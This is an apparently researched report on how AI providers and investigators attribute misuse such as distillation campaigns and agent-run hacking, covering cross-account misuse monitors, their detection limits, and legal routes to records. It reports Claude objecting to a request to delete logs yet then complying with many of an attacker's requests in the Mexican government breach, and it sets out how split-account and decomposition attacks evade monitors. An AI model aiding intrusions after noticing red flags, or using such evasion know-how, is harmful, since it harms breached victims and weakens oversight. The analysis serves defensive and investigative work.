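Alibaba's campaign left an unusually clear pattern because its software added a fixed prompt to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning between text tags before answering. Unrelated customers rarely send the same private prompt, and it doesn't change when the accounts do. Anthropic hasn't said how it recognised Alibaba's traffic in the second pool of accounts after banning the first, but the prompt would have been an obvious thing to look for.

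DeepSeek and Xiaomi used some of the same accounts as Alibaba, so Anthropic could not have separated Alibaba from them using account details alone and needed to examine the requests themselves.

The counts depend on which accounts the provider has linked to an operator. Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) that Anthropic had told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June. The September total is about five times as large, for a period that partly overlaps. Both figures may be right, since the campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. But Anthropic has not explained how much of the increase was new traffic and how much was old traffic that it had since linked to Alibaba.

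Moonshot's traffic was harder to interpret because users of its own Kimi models had written many of the prompts. Anthropic found that Moonshot was silently forwarding these users' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Spread evenly over the 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than six requests a day from each, which would not stand out. By contrast, Alibaba's accounts averaged up to about 860 exchanges each on its busiest day. The forwarded requests would also have misled an investigator, because they described the lives and work of Kimi's users, one of whom was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, and exposed some of their private data.

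Zhipu's case shows that one provider's logs can hold evidence of a campaign against another. Zhipu was collecting answers to hacking problems from the top model of another American developer, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude mainly to grade them. Anthropic also saw Zhipu's employees choose Claude Opus 4.6 and the other developer's model because they thought these had weaker safeguards than Claude Fable.

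Account linkage can also miss a company entirely. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it could obtain training data without prompting Claude itself. Anthropic learned of the purchases, possibly because it saw SenseTime use Claude to write its distillation software and monitor training runs. MiniMax set up a proxy service under a shell company with no obvious connection to it. The service sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, which Anthropic took as a sign that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations.

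Despite these numbers, the September report gives less information than the February one about how Anthropic identified each company. It describes in detail what the companies did with Claude but mostly not which records carried their names. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its internal infrastructure for developing models. Code for such a project may well contain the company's name or the names of its staff, but outsiders can't check whether this code did.

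### What long agent sessions reveal

An operator who runs an agent for weeks reveals much more about themselves than someone who asks a chatbot for one phishing email. Each time the agent resumes work, it sends the provider some of its instructions and earlier results.

GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, who targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in the computer and communication engineering school of a university in Hunan province. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic didn't publish the two students' names or explain how it identified them, but it would have been fairly easy if a student had used the same account for job applications, coursework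 and hacking.

The group's agents kept what Anthropic calls persistent campaign memory, which carried target lists, stolen credentials, the state of each attack and standing instructions from one session to the next. The group used shared tools and infrastructure to run intrusions, reconnaissance of foreign governments, research into flaws in security products, malware development and bulk document collection in parallel. Thirteen agents gathered the documents on a schedule, even when the students were away.

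A file loaded by several accounts can be as useful to investigators as several weaker links. Two accounts that load the same list of stolen passwords almost certainly belong to one operator or to people who work together, even if their network addresses differ. A file can also reveal relationships. In GTG-84002, an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood, one user loaded the same doctrine file into hundreds of sessions, and the file named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. Anthropic used this as part of its evidence when it linked the operation, with high confidence, to the country's government officials.

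In the GTG-10007 case, the memory files and sessions seem to have shown who was doing the work much more clearly than whom it was for. Anthropic describes the operation as espionage and says the document collection matched the priorities of Chinese state intelligence, but it names no agency that gave the orders. It also notes that the students' hands-on intrusions were all against victims inside China, although their automated work targeted organisations worldwide.

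Accounts used only for legitimate work can also help identify an operator, partly because people are least likely to hide who they are when doing ordinary work. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group in Russia that was building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine had been used only for ordinary freelance work, which is consistent with Anthropic's conclusion that the group was a small team of freelancers with both civilian and military jobs, not a state body.

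### What 832 banned accounts show

Investigators have also traditionally told hackers apart by their methods. AI weakens this evidence, since a beginner can now get a model to produce work that used to take an expert. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study by three Anthropic employees, gives some idea of how weakly a shared technique links two accounts. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

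About 67% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware. Even if two accounts with the same operator always had this in common, sharing it would give a likelihood ratio of at most about 1 ÷ 0.67 = 1.5. Only 6.5% of the accounts used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network, so sharing that technique gives a ratio of at most about 15. By comparison, a private prompt can give a ratio in the thousands. Combinations of techniques are more distinctive, but techniques tend to occur together, so investigators can't simply multiply their ratios.

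Skill is also a poor guide. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same study, the least skilled actors used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues also found that 80% of the actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so knowing which tool someone used does little to identify them. A Chinese state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic stopped in late 2025 used 30 techniques, about the same number as each of dozens of accounts that the study rated as medium risk. The campaign differed in how the attackers had connected the steps so that Claude could carry them out with little supervision.

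The 832 accounts are only some of those that Anthropic banned for hacking during the year. Guru and colleagues chose them because the records had enough detail to identify techniques, so the sample probably favours talkative users and long sessions over operators who split their work into small, vague requests. It also excludes anyone Anthropic failed to notice. The researchers use "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, so an operator who held five of the accounts would presumably count as five actors.

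This matters for the study's best-known result, that the share of actors with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The score includes how much the model contributed and what harm resulted, so it measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack was to succeed. The figures don't show how many separate operators there were in either half.

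### Detecting misuse when only the prompts are left

Academic researchers have mostly studied the harder case where the operator has removed the useful network and payment evidence. Many defences against misuse look for patterns in one user's history, so they need to know who the user is. *Magnet* (2026) describes a system that detects harmful work spread over many sessions, but only under a single user ID, and leaves linking accounts by IP address to future work. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) acknowledges the same limit and notes that changing accounts takes money and effort and may create patterns that a provider can detect.

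*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that compares requests across accounts. An ordinary safety filter first scores how suspicious each request is. The system then converts the request to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from other users. If a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model checks them together to determine whether they form one attack. The monitor noticeably slows only about 1% of traffic.

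The new monitor was tested on simulated traffic that contained hacking tasks split between accounts. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of the attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor caught 75% and wrongly refused 2.7%. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new monitor caught 66% and the standard one 55%, with about 1.5% of harmless conversations wrongly refused. The improvement is modest, and the proportion of harmful traffic at a large provider is probably much lower than in either test. A 1.5% rate would also mean 15,000 wrong refusals per million harmless conversations, which seems far too many for automatic blocking, though the same signals could help investigators decide where to look.

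Brown and colleagues also had six people attack the monitor for two months. The attackers tended to reuse variants of the same trick after switching user IDs, so the monitor caught some attacks it was not designed to catch. The fixed batches in the Bangladeshi case showed that real operators also reuse their work.

#### How much can prompts prove?

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested whether a provider could find a distillation campaign from the prompts alone. Khilar used real chat logs, treated each hashed IP address as an account, and planted groups of 50 cooperating accounts in the weekly traffic. Each planted account sent about as many prompts as a normal user. The monitor looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction, and compared each week's most unusual group with the most unusual groups from earlier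 weeks.

In a final test on logs that Khilar had set aside, the monitor caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks and raised false alarms in about 2% of weeks. In earlier tests, monitors that judged each account separately caught almost no campaigns. An early version of the monitor flagged very few innocent accounts in those tests, but it found only 12% to 31% of each campaign's accounts. An alarm would therefore give investigators a good starting point but not a full list of the accounts involved.

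The main difficulty is that ordinary users also coordinate. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company's scripts may send one template from several accounts. Khilar simulated harmless customers using three or ten accounts to test a model on a standard set of maths problems. These customers set off the alarm in about 80% of weeks, as often as real distillation did.

Khilar also gives a mathematical limit. Suppose a harmless group whose prompts look statistically identical to the campaign's appears in a fraction π of weeks, independently of the other traffic. If the provider accepts false alarms in a fraction α of weeks, no test based on prompts can catch the campaign in more than α/π of weeks. With α at 1% and π at 20%, the best possible detection rate is 5%. As in the public tool example, a match is worth little when innocent accounts often have it too. Moonshot's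 forwarded requests are an extreme case because they came from real users, so a provider may be unable to distinguish them from its own customers' requests by prompts alone.

The results also got much worse at realistic scale. The planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but 50 accounts among 100,000 would be only 0.05%. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms low. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), by Sun, Zhao and colleagues, finds a related limit for harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests. A useful defence is possible when ordinary requests come in persistent, recognisable groups, but not when the groups are new and indistinguishable.

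*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a test that doesn't examine accounts individually. It compares a whole window of incoming traffic, possibly from many users, with past windows of harmless traffic. This could reveal a campaign even when its requests are mixed with other people's, but the provider would still have to find the accounts responsible.

Prompts are much more useful when an investigator already has other evidence. When Khilar gave the monitor 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the whole campaign by looking for accounts that moved with the known ones. This is a best case, since Khilar also told the monitor how large the campaign was and set the threshold using the test data. Still, it suggests that a provider could sensibly start with a few accounts that share a payment card or a proxy, use their prompts to find others,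 and then check the new accounts' metadata for independent support.

A model provider can link only the accounts on its own service. According to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned in September 2026 that distillers had spread their activity over model providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface. The agencies advised American AI companies to get better at detecting unusual prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use. But when requests come through an aggregator, the model provider may have only the aggregator's account details, not the user's.

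## What do hosts, registrars and payment firms add?

When a model provider can trace misuse only as far as a middleman, records from hosts, registrars and payment companies may help investigators trace it further. These records help most when they exactly match the model provider's on some detail, such as an IP address, domain name or card.

| Record | How long companies usually keep it | What outsiders can see without legal process | What may match a model provider's records |
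|---|---|---|---|
| Registrar's customer details | For .com and most other generic endings, at least 15 months after the registrar stops managing the domain | Registration date, registrar, technical settings and often the registrant's country | Domain names in prompts, code or an agent's logs |
| Host's customer and billing details | Usually years, for tax and accounting | Which company controls an IP address | The address of a server that calls the model |
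| Host's traffic and log-in records | Often days to months | Nothing, unless the customer leaves a server open | The address and exact time of a request |
| Payment company's identity checks and transactions | At least five years at banks in the US and EU | The merchant's name on a customer's statement; most cryptocurrency transfers | A card, a payment date and amount, or a wallet address in a prompt |

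### Registrars and the traces a domain leaves

Before 2018, anyone could look up a .com domain and usually find its registrant's name, postal address, email and phone number, unless the registrant had paid for a privacy service. That year the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect, and ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, let registrars hide most personal details. An investigator can still ask a registrar for them with a reason, but the registrar decides whether to share them unless a court orders it to.

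The hidden registration details may be false, but ICANN's rules require registrars to check that an email address or phone number works, so at least one contact should reach somebody. A registrar's account records are often more useful, because they show how the customer paid, where they logged in from and which other domains they bought.

Some country-code domains have stricter rules. One of the domains in the dating-app case ended in .us, which has long required registrants to have a connection to the United States and barred them from using privacy services. The Chinese studio, or somebody acting for it, must therefore have declared such a connection. The declaration may well have been false, but it would give an investigator a name or address to check.

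Passive DNS databases show a domain's history without the registrar's help. They collect DNS servers' responses when a computer looks up a domain's IP address. The records show which addresses a domain has used and when, but usually not who visited it. An investigator can also start with a server's address and list the domains that have pointed to it. Several security companies sell access to these databases, and some go back more than a decade.

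A site needs a certificate to offer an encrypted connection, and since 2018 the main browsers have expected certificate issuers to record new certificates in free public logs. Each entry lists the domains the certificate covers, so an operator who puts ten sites on one certificate publicly links them. The logs can also reveal a site before it opens, since operators often get the certificate first.

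Both sources can make unrelated sites look connected. Thousands of sites may use the same address because they share a cheap host or a protection service such as Cloudflare, and some hosts have put unrelated customers on one certificate. As with the proxy addresses in the previous section, investigators need to know how many unrelated customers would produce the same match.

#### Seventy news sites and one agency

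GTG-54002, the French advertising agency's network of fake news sites, shows how much investigators can learn from these records. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, or roughly 127 articles per site. The sites took opposing political sides, so a reader comparing two of them would have had little reason to connect them.

The ten-week burst of registrations from France in mid-2025 was weak evidence by itself, since many unrelated people register domains there in any such period. But each site had a matching X account, and more than 250 other accounts commented on the sites' stories. The operator had created most of these accounts in June and July, in the same period as the sites. On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo within three minutes of each other.

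Outsiders could have found all of this, and it is good evidence that the sites belonged together. The shared deployment was stronger evidence, because sites with separate owners often share an IP address but are very unlikely to share a deployment. The deployment also led to a single customer account at the host. The articles were also written with a single Claude account, in a fixed format with exact character limits and three or four internal links each.

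Anthropic has not explained how it identified LKM Company as the network's owner. The name may have come from the Claude account, the hosting records or the prompts. The agency apparently ran the network alongside its normal commercial business, and a working company leaves more ordinary records than someone using a false name.

Anthropic did not find out who had paid the agency. It suspected one or more customers with an interest in the Congolese conflict, partly because the fake personas that first followed the network's X accounts were mostly tied to Congo. But only 318 of the articles, under 4% of the total, were about Congo. The agency's invoices and bank statements would probably show who paid, but a model provider doesn't have those.

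Registration dates also help investigators estimate when an operation began. Anthropic linked a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul. The platform ran about a thousand fake X accounts and a news site called Malaysia Pulse, whose domain was registered on 10 May 2026. An investigator can look for a hosting bill, a payment or a new model account from around that day.

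### What hosts record

If an operator's server calls a model directly, the model provider logs the server's IP address and the time. Public registries show which company controls that address. The operator can't simply make up an address, because the model's reply has to return to the address it gives. The host can then look up which customer was using the address. It needs the exact time, since hosts pass addresses from one customer to the next. If several customers share an address, the host also needs the port number, which distinguishes their connections.

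Investigators often have to act quickly. By default, Amazon's cloud lets customers look back over 90 days of management actions in their accounts, and Google's keeps a similar log for 400 days. Neither keeps a full record of network traffic unless the customer turns one on. Investigators who start six months after the misuse may find the customer's name and bills but no longer be able to show what the server did.

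The Russian freelancers who built the drone-swarm software connected to Claude through commercial virtual private servers, which are rented shares of larger machines, and trained their own models on a rented computer with graphics processors. One or more hosts probably had billing records for the group. But if an operator uses a proxy service, the IP address belongs to the proxy's server, and the host can identify only its customer, the proxy service.

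#### The firewall campaign

Some of the best evidence about attackers who use several AI models has come from servers the attackers left open to the internet. Security companies scan for such servers all the time and can read an open folder without the host's cooperation.

Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking actor broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, devices that protect company networks, in over 55 countries by trying commonly reused passwords on login pages exposed to the internet. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, came across a publicly accessible server holding the campaign's tools during routine work, according to its report *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). The actor had stored AI-written attack plans, stolen firewall settings and the source code of custom tools there, all unencrypted.

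From these files, AWS concluded that the actor used at least two commercial model providers. One model wrote tools and planned attacks. The actor used the other for help moving further into a particular network, and once gave an AI service a victim's complete internal layout, including machine names and working credentials. The campaign did not appear to use Amazon's cloud, so these conclusions did not depend on customer records.

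AWS did not name the model providers. CyberInsider's *Hacker used AI to breach 600 FortiGate appliances across 55 countries* describes separate research by Hunt.io, a company that tracks attackers' servers. Hunt.io found a program called ARXON that sent information about victims' networks to DeepSeek and Claude and got back attack plans. Cyber Security News (2026) also names these two models and says that a misconfigured server exposed the software. The accounts agree that several models were used, but Hunt.io and AWS may have read the same server, in which case they are not independent evidence.

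A model provider could have used these files to find the actor's accounts. Searching its logs for the victim's machine names would probably turn up only the actor and perhaps the victim's own staff. An API key left in the files would narrow the search further, since each key belongs to exactly one customer. AWS says it shared technical evidence with "relevant partners", but doesn't say whether these included the model providers.

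The files did not identify the actor. The Russian-language notes and the indiscriminate choice of victims suggested one person or a small group seeking money. AWS published two server addresses from the campaign. The one or two companies hosting those servers presumably had customer records, but AWS hasn't said whether anyone obtained them.

#### The breach of Mexican government bodies

Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) summarises findings by the Israeli start-up Gambit Security about a single operator who broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit learned what had happened from material on servers that the attacker controlled. The material included the attacker's conversations with Claude, which were accessible online, according to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million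 Mexican Government*. At the tax authority alone, the attacker reached about 195 million taxpayer records. That is more than Mexico's population of around 130 million, so some records must be duplicates or belong to companies or people who have died.

An attacker who gets an agent to wipe a victim's logs still leaves a record of the request with the model provider, unless the account has zero data retention. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that the attacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to report security flaws, and told Claude to delete logs and command history. Claude objected that "specific instructions about deleting logs and hiding history are red flags", but later complied with many of the attacker's requests. The attacker also left a record of the request on an open server.

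Other companies have confirmed important parts of Gambit's account. Gambit asked Dragos, an industrial security company, to help examine an intrusion at a water utility serving the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* analysed more than 350 files from the operation, mostly attack scripts written by AI. It found that Claude planned the intrusion and built the tools, while OpenAI's GPT models did analytical work. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes a news report that Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved.

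This makes the Mexican case the better documented of the two, at least for Claude, because a model provider matched an outsider's evidence to accounts on its own service. But the hacker is still unknown in the coverage. The transcripts contain Spanish-language prompts and many details of the attacker's methods, but these don't identify a person.

#### Similar attacks in the same region

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a campaign against a transport organisation, federal ministries and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. The attackers ran NextChat, an open-source chat interface that can connect to several providers' models, on their attack servers. People who install NextChat often store their API keys on the server, so an investigator with a copy of such a server could learn which providers to contact and which accounts to ask about.

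The targets resemble those in Gambit's case, but that doesn't establish that one operator was behind both. Trend Micro studied two AI-driven campaigns against governments and financial organisations in Latin America and found strikingly similar tactics, but concluded that the groups were probably separate. As with the 832 banned accounts, similar methods are weak evidence of a common operator. A shared server or API key would be much stronger evidence.

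### What payment companies record

Customers who pay a model provider by card usually type the number into a form run by a payment processor, so the provider may never see it in full. The processor sends back the last four digits, some details about the issuer and often a card fingerprint, a code that stands for that card number. If 40 accounts use one card, they share a fingerprint, and the provider can link them without knowing who owns the card.

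Payment processors such as Stripe normally give each merchant a different fingerprint for the same card, which protects customers' privacy. This means two model providers usually can't find a common customer by comparing card fingerprints. A processor that serves both could identify the customer, and so could the bank that issued the card.

Virtual cards also weaken the method within a single provider. An issuer can create a new number for each purchase, and each number has its own fingerprint. The first six to eight digits still identify the issuer or card programme. If one in 200 unrelated customers uses the same programme, the likelihood ratio for sharing it is at most 200, which raises odds of 1 to 1,000,000 only to 1 to 5,000. The issuer knows that one customer created all the numbers, so the provider could learn more from a single reply by the issuer than from thousands of comparisons.

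Tracing a stolen card leads to its victim, as tracing a stolen API key does. The victim will probably dispute the charge with their bank, and a provider that receives disputes on 30 new accounts in a month has a reason to look for other things those accounts have in common. Disputes can take weeks to arrive, and by then the operator has probably stopped using the accounts.

An operator's earnings go through different companies. Someone who bought coins in the fake dating apps could look for the merchant's name on their card statement, and an investigator could buy coins and do the same, both without legal process. The name may belong to a shell company or a payment intermediary, but the processor should know who signed the merchant contract and which bank account received the payouts. The bank must normally check who owns that account. Criminals get around this by paying other people to open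 accounts or lend them theirs, so the named account holder may know very little.

#### Tracing cryptocurrency

Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other cryptocurrencies record every transfer on a blockchain, a ledger that anyone can search. The ledger shows addresses instead of names, and one person can have any number of addresses. Investigators therefore try to group the addresses that belong to one owner, then follow the money to a company that knows the owner's name.

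A Bitcoin payment often combines coins from several addresses. The sender needs the secret key for each one, so investigators usually assume that one person or company controls them all. Later payments may add more addresses to the group. Most Ethereum users spend from one long-lived address, so investigators look instead at where its money first came from and which addresses it repeatedly transacts with.

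If the money reaches an exchange, a company that trades cryptocurrency for ordinary money, the exchange should know whose account received it. The public trail normally ends there, because exchanges pool their customers' funds and record who owns what in their own books. The largest stablecoin issuers can also freeze tokens at a particular address, but they usually know the identity only of customers who buy or redeem tokens directly with them.

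Mixers interrupt the trail earlier by pooling many people's deposits and paying out to new addresses. Suppose 500 people each deposit one or more coins, in one-coin units. A withdrawal of one coin could belong to any of them. But if someone withdraws ten coins to one address and only six people deposited at least ten, the owner is probably one of those six. A careful user could avoid this by withdrawing to several addresses over several months. Some cryptocurrencies, such as Monero, hide senders, recipients and amounts by default. When a service swaps one currency for another, investigators have to match transfers on two ledgers.

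Weak identity checks can make an otherwise sound trace fail. If the money ends up in an exchange account that the operator verified with someone else's identity, as GTG-50020's methods allowed, the exchange's records lead to an innocent person.

### What the threat reports disclose about money

The published threat reports include very little payment evidence. For the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, Anthropic lists storage locations, Telegram groups and IP addresses as indicators, but no cryptocurrency wallets. GTG-50020 tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data, either from the victim or from buyers on criminal forums, and Anthropic doesn't say where the money was supposed to go. Providers may have more evidence than they publish, because publishing wallet addresses would warn the operator and publishing card details could expose victims.

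Anthropic linked the operation against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates and found that the person running it had funded a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts. It doesn't describe the payments, so readers can't tell whether it saw transactions or read about the funding in the operator's documents. Funding claims in such documents can be exaggerated, and Anthropic could not verify the Russian drone developers' claim to have money from the Ministry of Defence and two state funding bodies.

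No provider has published a case in which it credits a payment record with revealing who an operator was. Even in the DeepSeek case, shared payment methods only helped to link the accounts. The most promising lead may be in the ShinyHunters case, where one attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 through the platform HackerOne from two companies that they had also broken into and extorted. Bounty platforms generally need payout and tax details, and anyone who wants to be paid has a good reason to provide a working account. Anthropic doesn't say whether the payments took place or whether anyone followed them up.

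### Which joins hold

The strongest link is usually between the records of a model provider and those of the company hosting a server that calls the model directly. Both companies' machines record the same connection automatically, so neither has to rely on a name the operator typed into a form. An API key or a victim's machine names found on an exposed server can also link the two companies' records, even after the traffic logs are gone. Registrars' records are useful for showing that several sites belong together but less reliable for naming the owner.

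Investigators usually fail to link a model provider's records to those of the company that receives the operator's income. A conversation that persuades someone to buy coins contains no transaction number, and the payment record doesn't mention the conversation, so investigators need evidence that connects the two, such as the app's code, a victim's card statement or a wallet address in a prompt.

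## What can courts and police compel?

Many hosts, registrars and payment companies will not share customer records with outsiders on request. Police and prosecutors can compel a company to hand over records through legal process, meaning a subpoena, court order, warrant or foreign equivalent. A company harmed by the misuse can also sue. American law matters to investigators everywhere because the largest model providers and many hosts are American. So are the registries that run the .com, .net and .org endings, under which registrars sell individual names.

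### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what communications and storage companies may give to the government, and sets out which kind of legal process is needed for each kind of data. The police have to show more to get more revealing data.

A subpoena is the easiest to get because it doesn't need a judge's approval. Prosecutors issue one through a grand jury, and some agencies issue their own. For customers of a company that the Act covers, it yields a fixed list of basic facts: name and address, length and type of service, session times, assigned network addresses, and the card or bank account used to pay. These facts include what an investigator needs to approach a card issuer or a host.

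To get an order under section 2703(d) of the Act, investigators must give a judge specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to a criminal investigation. The order lets them obtain other records about the account but not its contents. A model provider's records could include a log of the time, IP address, model and length of every request. Such a log might well show that 40 accounts were acting together, even without their prompts.

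Police need a warrant to read a user's prompts, and a judge issues one only on probable cause, a higher standard than relevance. The text of the 1986 Stored Communications Act lets police obtain some stored content without a warrant, but in *United States v. Warshak* (2010) a federal appeals court ruled that the government needs one for emails held by a provider. Technology companies now generally insist on a warrant for content. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent for content, and a subpoena, court order or warrant for other user data.

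Under section 2703(f), investigators can also send a preservation request without court approval. The provider must then keep its existing records for 90 days, and for another 90 if investigators renew the request. It doesn't have to record anything new, and it discloses nothing until investigators return with a subpoena, order or warrant.

| Legal process | Who approves it | From a model provider | From a cloud host | From a registrar |
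|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Prosecutor or agency | Name, email, payment source, session times and addresses | The same details for the person renting the server | Usually the customer file |
| Section 2703(d) order | Judge, on specific facts | Log of requests, without their text | Traffic records, if the host keeps them | Seldom needed |
| Warrant | Judge, on probable cause | Prompts, outputs, uploaded files and agents' stored notes | The data on the rented machine | Emails or sites that it hosts for the customer |
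| Preservation request | Nobody outside the agency | Freezes all of the above | Freezes all of the above | Freezes the records if the Act covers the company; otherwise depends on goodwill |

The registrar column differs because a company that only sells domain names probably falls outside the Act. An older U.S. Department of Justice manual tells investigators to first classify the company, which may fit neither of the Act's two categories. If it fits neither, investigators can use an ordinary subpoena to get its business records. They also commonly subpoena payment companies, and a separate law protects bank customers.

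Even a valid demand to OpenAI can fail if it doesn't include enough information to identify the account unambiguously, so police who know only that somebody used ChatGPT get nothing. OpenAI also tells users about a demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it or the circumstances are exceptional. Police who don't want to warn the user therefore usually need a court order that forbids the company to notify the user.

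### Do AI chats and agent logs fit the Act?

Congress wrote the Act for two kinds of company. An electronic communication service, such as an email provider, lets people send and receive messages. A remote computing service stores or processes data for the public. A chatbot looks a little like both, and courts have had few chances to decide how the definitions apply to it.

Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that the Act clearly covers chatbots. For more than 20 years, courts have treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication, even though only a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search terms and web form entries as the contents of communications. A prompt resembles both, and the model's reply reveals what the prompt was about. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the law firm Perkins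 Coie agreed that many chatbots probably belong to both categories.

The main difficulty is that the Act covers content stored at a remote computing service only if the provider holds it solely to store or process it for the customer, without permission to read it for other purposes. Model providers read some chats to detect misuse, and several train new models on them. In 2024 a California appeals court ruled against Snap and Meta on this ground, finding that the Act does not protect customers' content that companies may use for their own business. The state's supreme court agreed to review the decision.

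If other courts applied that reasoning to AI chats, the Act would no longer require a warrant for them, and parties in civil lawsuits might be able to subpoena them. The Fourth Amendment's limits on searches would still apply to police. A commentary from Best Lawyers argues that the amendment protects prompts, based on *Warshak* and on *Chatrie*, a 2026 Supreme Court case about phone location data in which the court refused to treat sharing data with a company as giving up privacy.

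Agent logs are harder to classify than chats. One session may contain the operator's instructions, commands the agent ran, pages it read and files from a victim's machine. The instructions are fairly clearly contents, while the time of each command is a record about the account. A list of web addresses the agent visited could be either, because a full address may include search terms. An investigator who wants the whole log would be wise to get a warrant, since evidence obtained with the wrong process may be useless in court.

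The same session may also leave copies with a search service, a code host and whoever runs the agent software, and investigators can serve legal demands on each one separately. The panel thought users might find it harder to claim privacy when so many companies have access to their data.

If the operator used a stolen API key, a subpoena yields only the key owner's details, and a warrant returns the operator's prompts mixed with the owner's.

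### Warrants for prompts

Pfefferkorn discusses two federal warrants. A Homeland Security Investigations agent in Maine obtained one of them against OpenAI, and it became public in 2025. The investigators did not know the suspect's identity, but they knew a prompt and ChatGPT's answer to it, and they wanted the account behind them. Pfefferkorn calls this a reverse prompt warrant because investigators start from the text and look for the person. The agent's application cited the Stored Communications Act, which suggests that the government thinks the Act covers ChatGPT. However, it cited the provisions for both kinds of company that the Act covers, and the agent may have copied a template for email warrants.

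The second warrant went to xAI, the maker of the Grok model. The FBI already knew who the suspect was and obtained the suspect's prompts. The warrant is sealed, so the public can't tell which law it relied on. Under its policy, xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which is more flexible than OpenAI's policy.

Reverse prompt warrants could be very useful against operators who use several providers. The intruder in the Mexican government breaches, for example, left conversations with Claude on an open server. Police who found such a transcript could use one of these warrants to make the model provider identify the account that produced it, even if every name and address in the case were false. The text would have to be rare, because a search for "write a polite payment reminder" could return the accounts of thousands of innocent people.

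The law professor Paul Ohm, whom Pfefferkorn cites, argues that the Act probably doesn't authorise reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. The warrant to OpenAI covered only one account, so it did not test how broad such a search can legally be. Pfefferkorn expects litigation over how *Chatrie* applies to AI.

Companies can also limit what courts and police obtain by changing what they store. Warrants for location data on everyone near a crime scene came to make up more than a quarter of all warrants that Google received in the United States. Google later changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them. Similarly, a model provider with zero data retention for a customer cannot hand over that customer's past prompts in response to a warrant.

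### How often do governments ask?

OpenAI receives many more government requests for user data than it did two years ago. The first two rows below come from its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2024 and the equivalent report for late 2025, and the third comes from its *Trust & transparency* page. Anthropic's figures come from its report for early 2025 and its *Government Requests Report* for the rest of that year.

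| Company and period | Requests for account details only | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

Requests to OpenAI for content rose about elevenfold in 18 months. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 requests for account details. Anthropic provided data for both content requests it received but for only 7 of the 20 other requests. It also received 7 preservation requests, covering 29 accounts. In September 2026, the latest period listed in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* was the second half of 2025.

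Neither company publishes what the requests were about. Many probably concern ordinary suspects whose chats might contain evidence, as in the xAI case. The requests also cover far fewer accounts than providers ban. All of Anthropic's requests in late 2025, including preservation requests, covered at most 92 accounts, while the three distillation campaigns it described in February 2026 used about 24,000. Most published attributions are therefore probably based on what the companies could see without a court's help.

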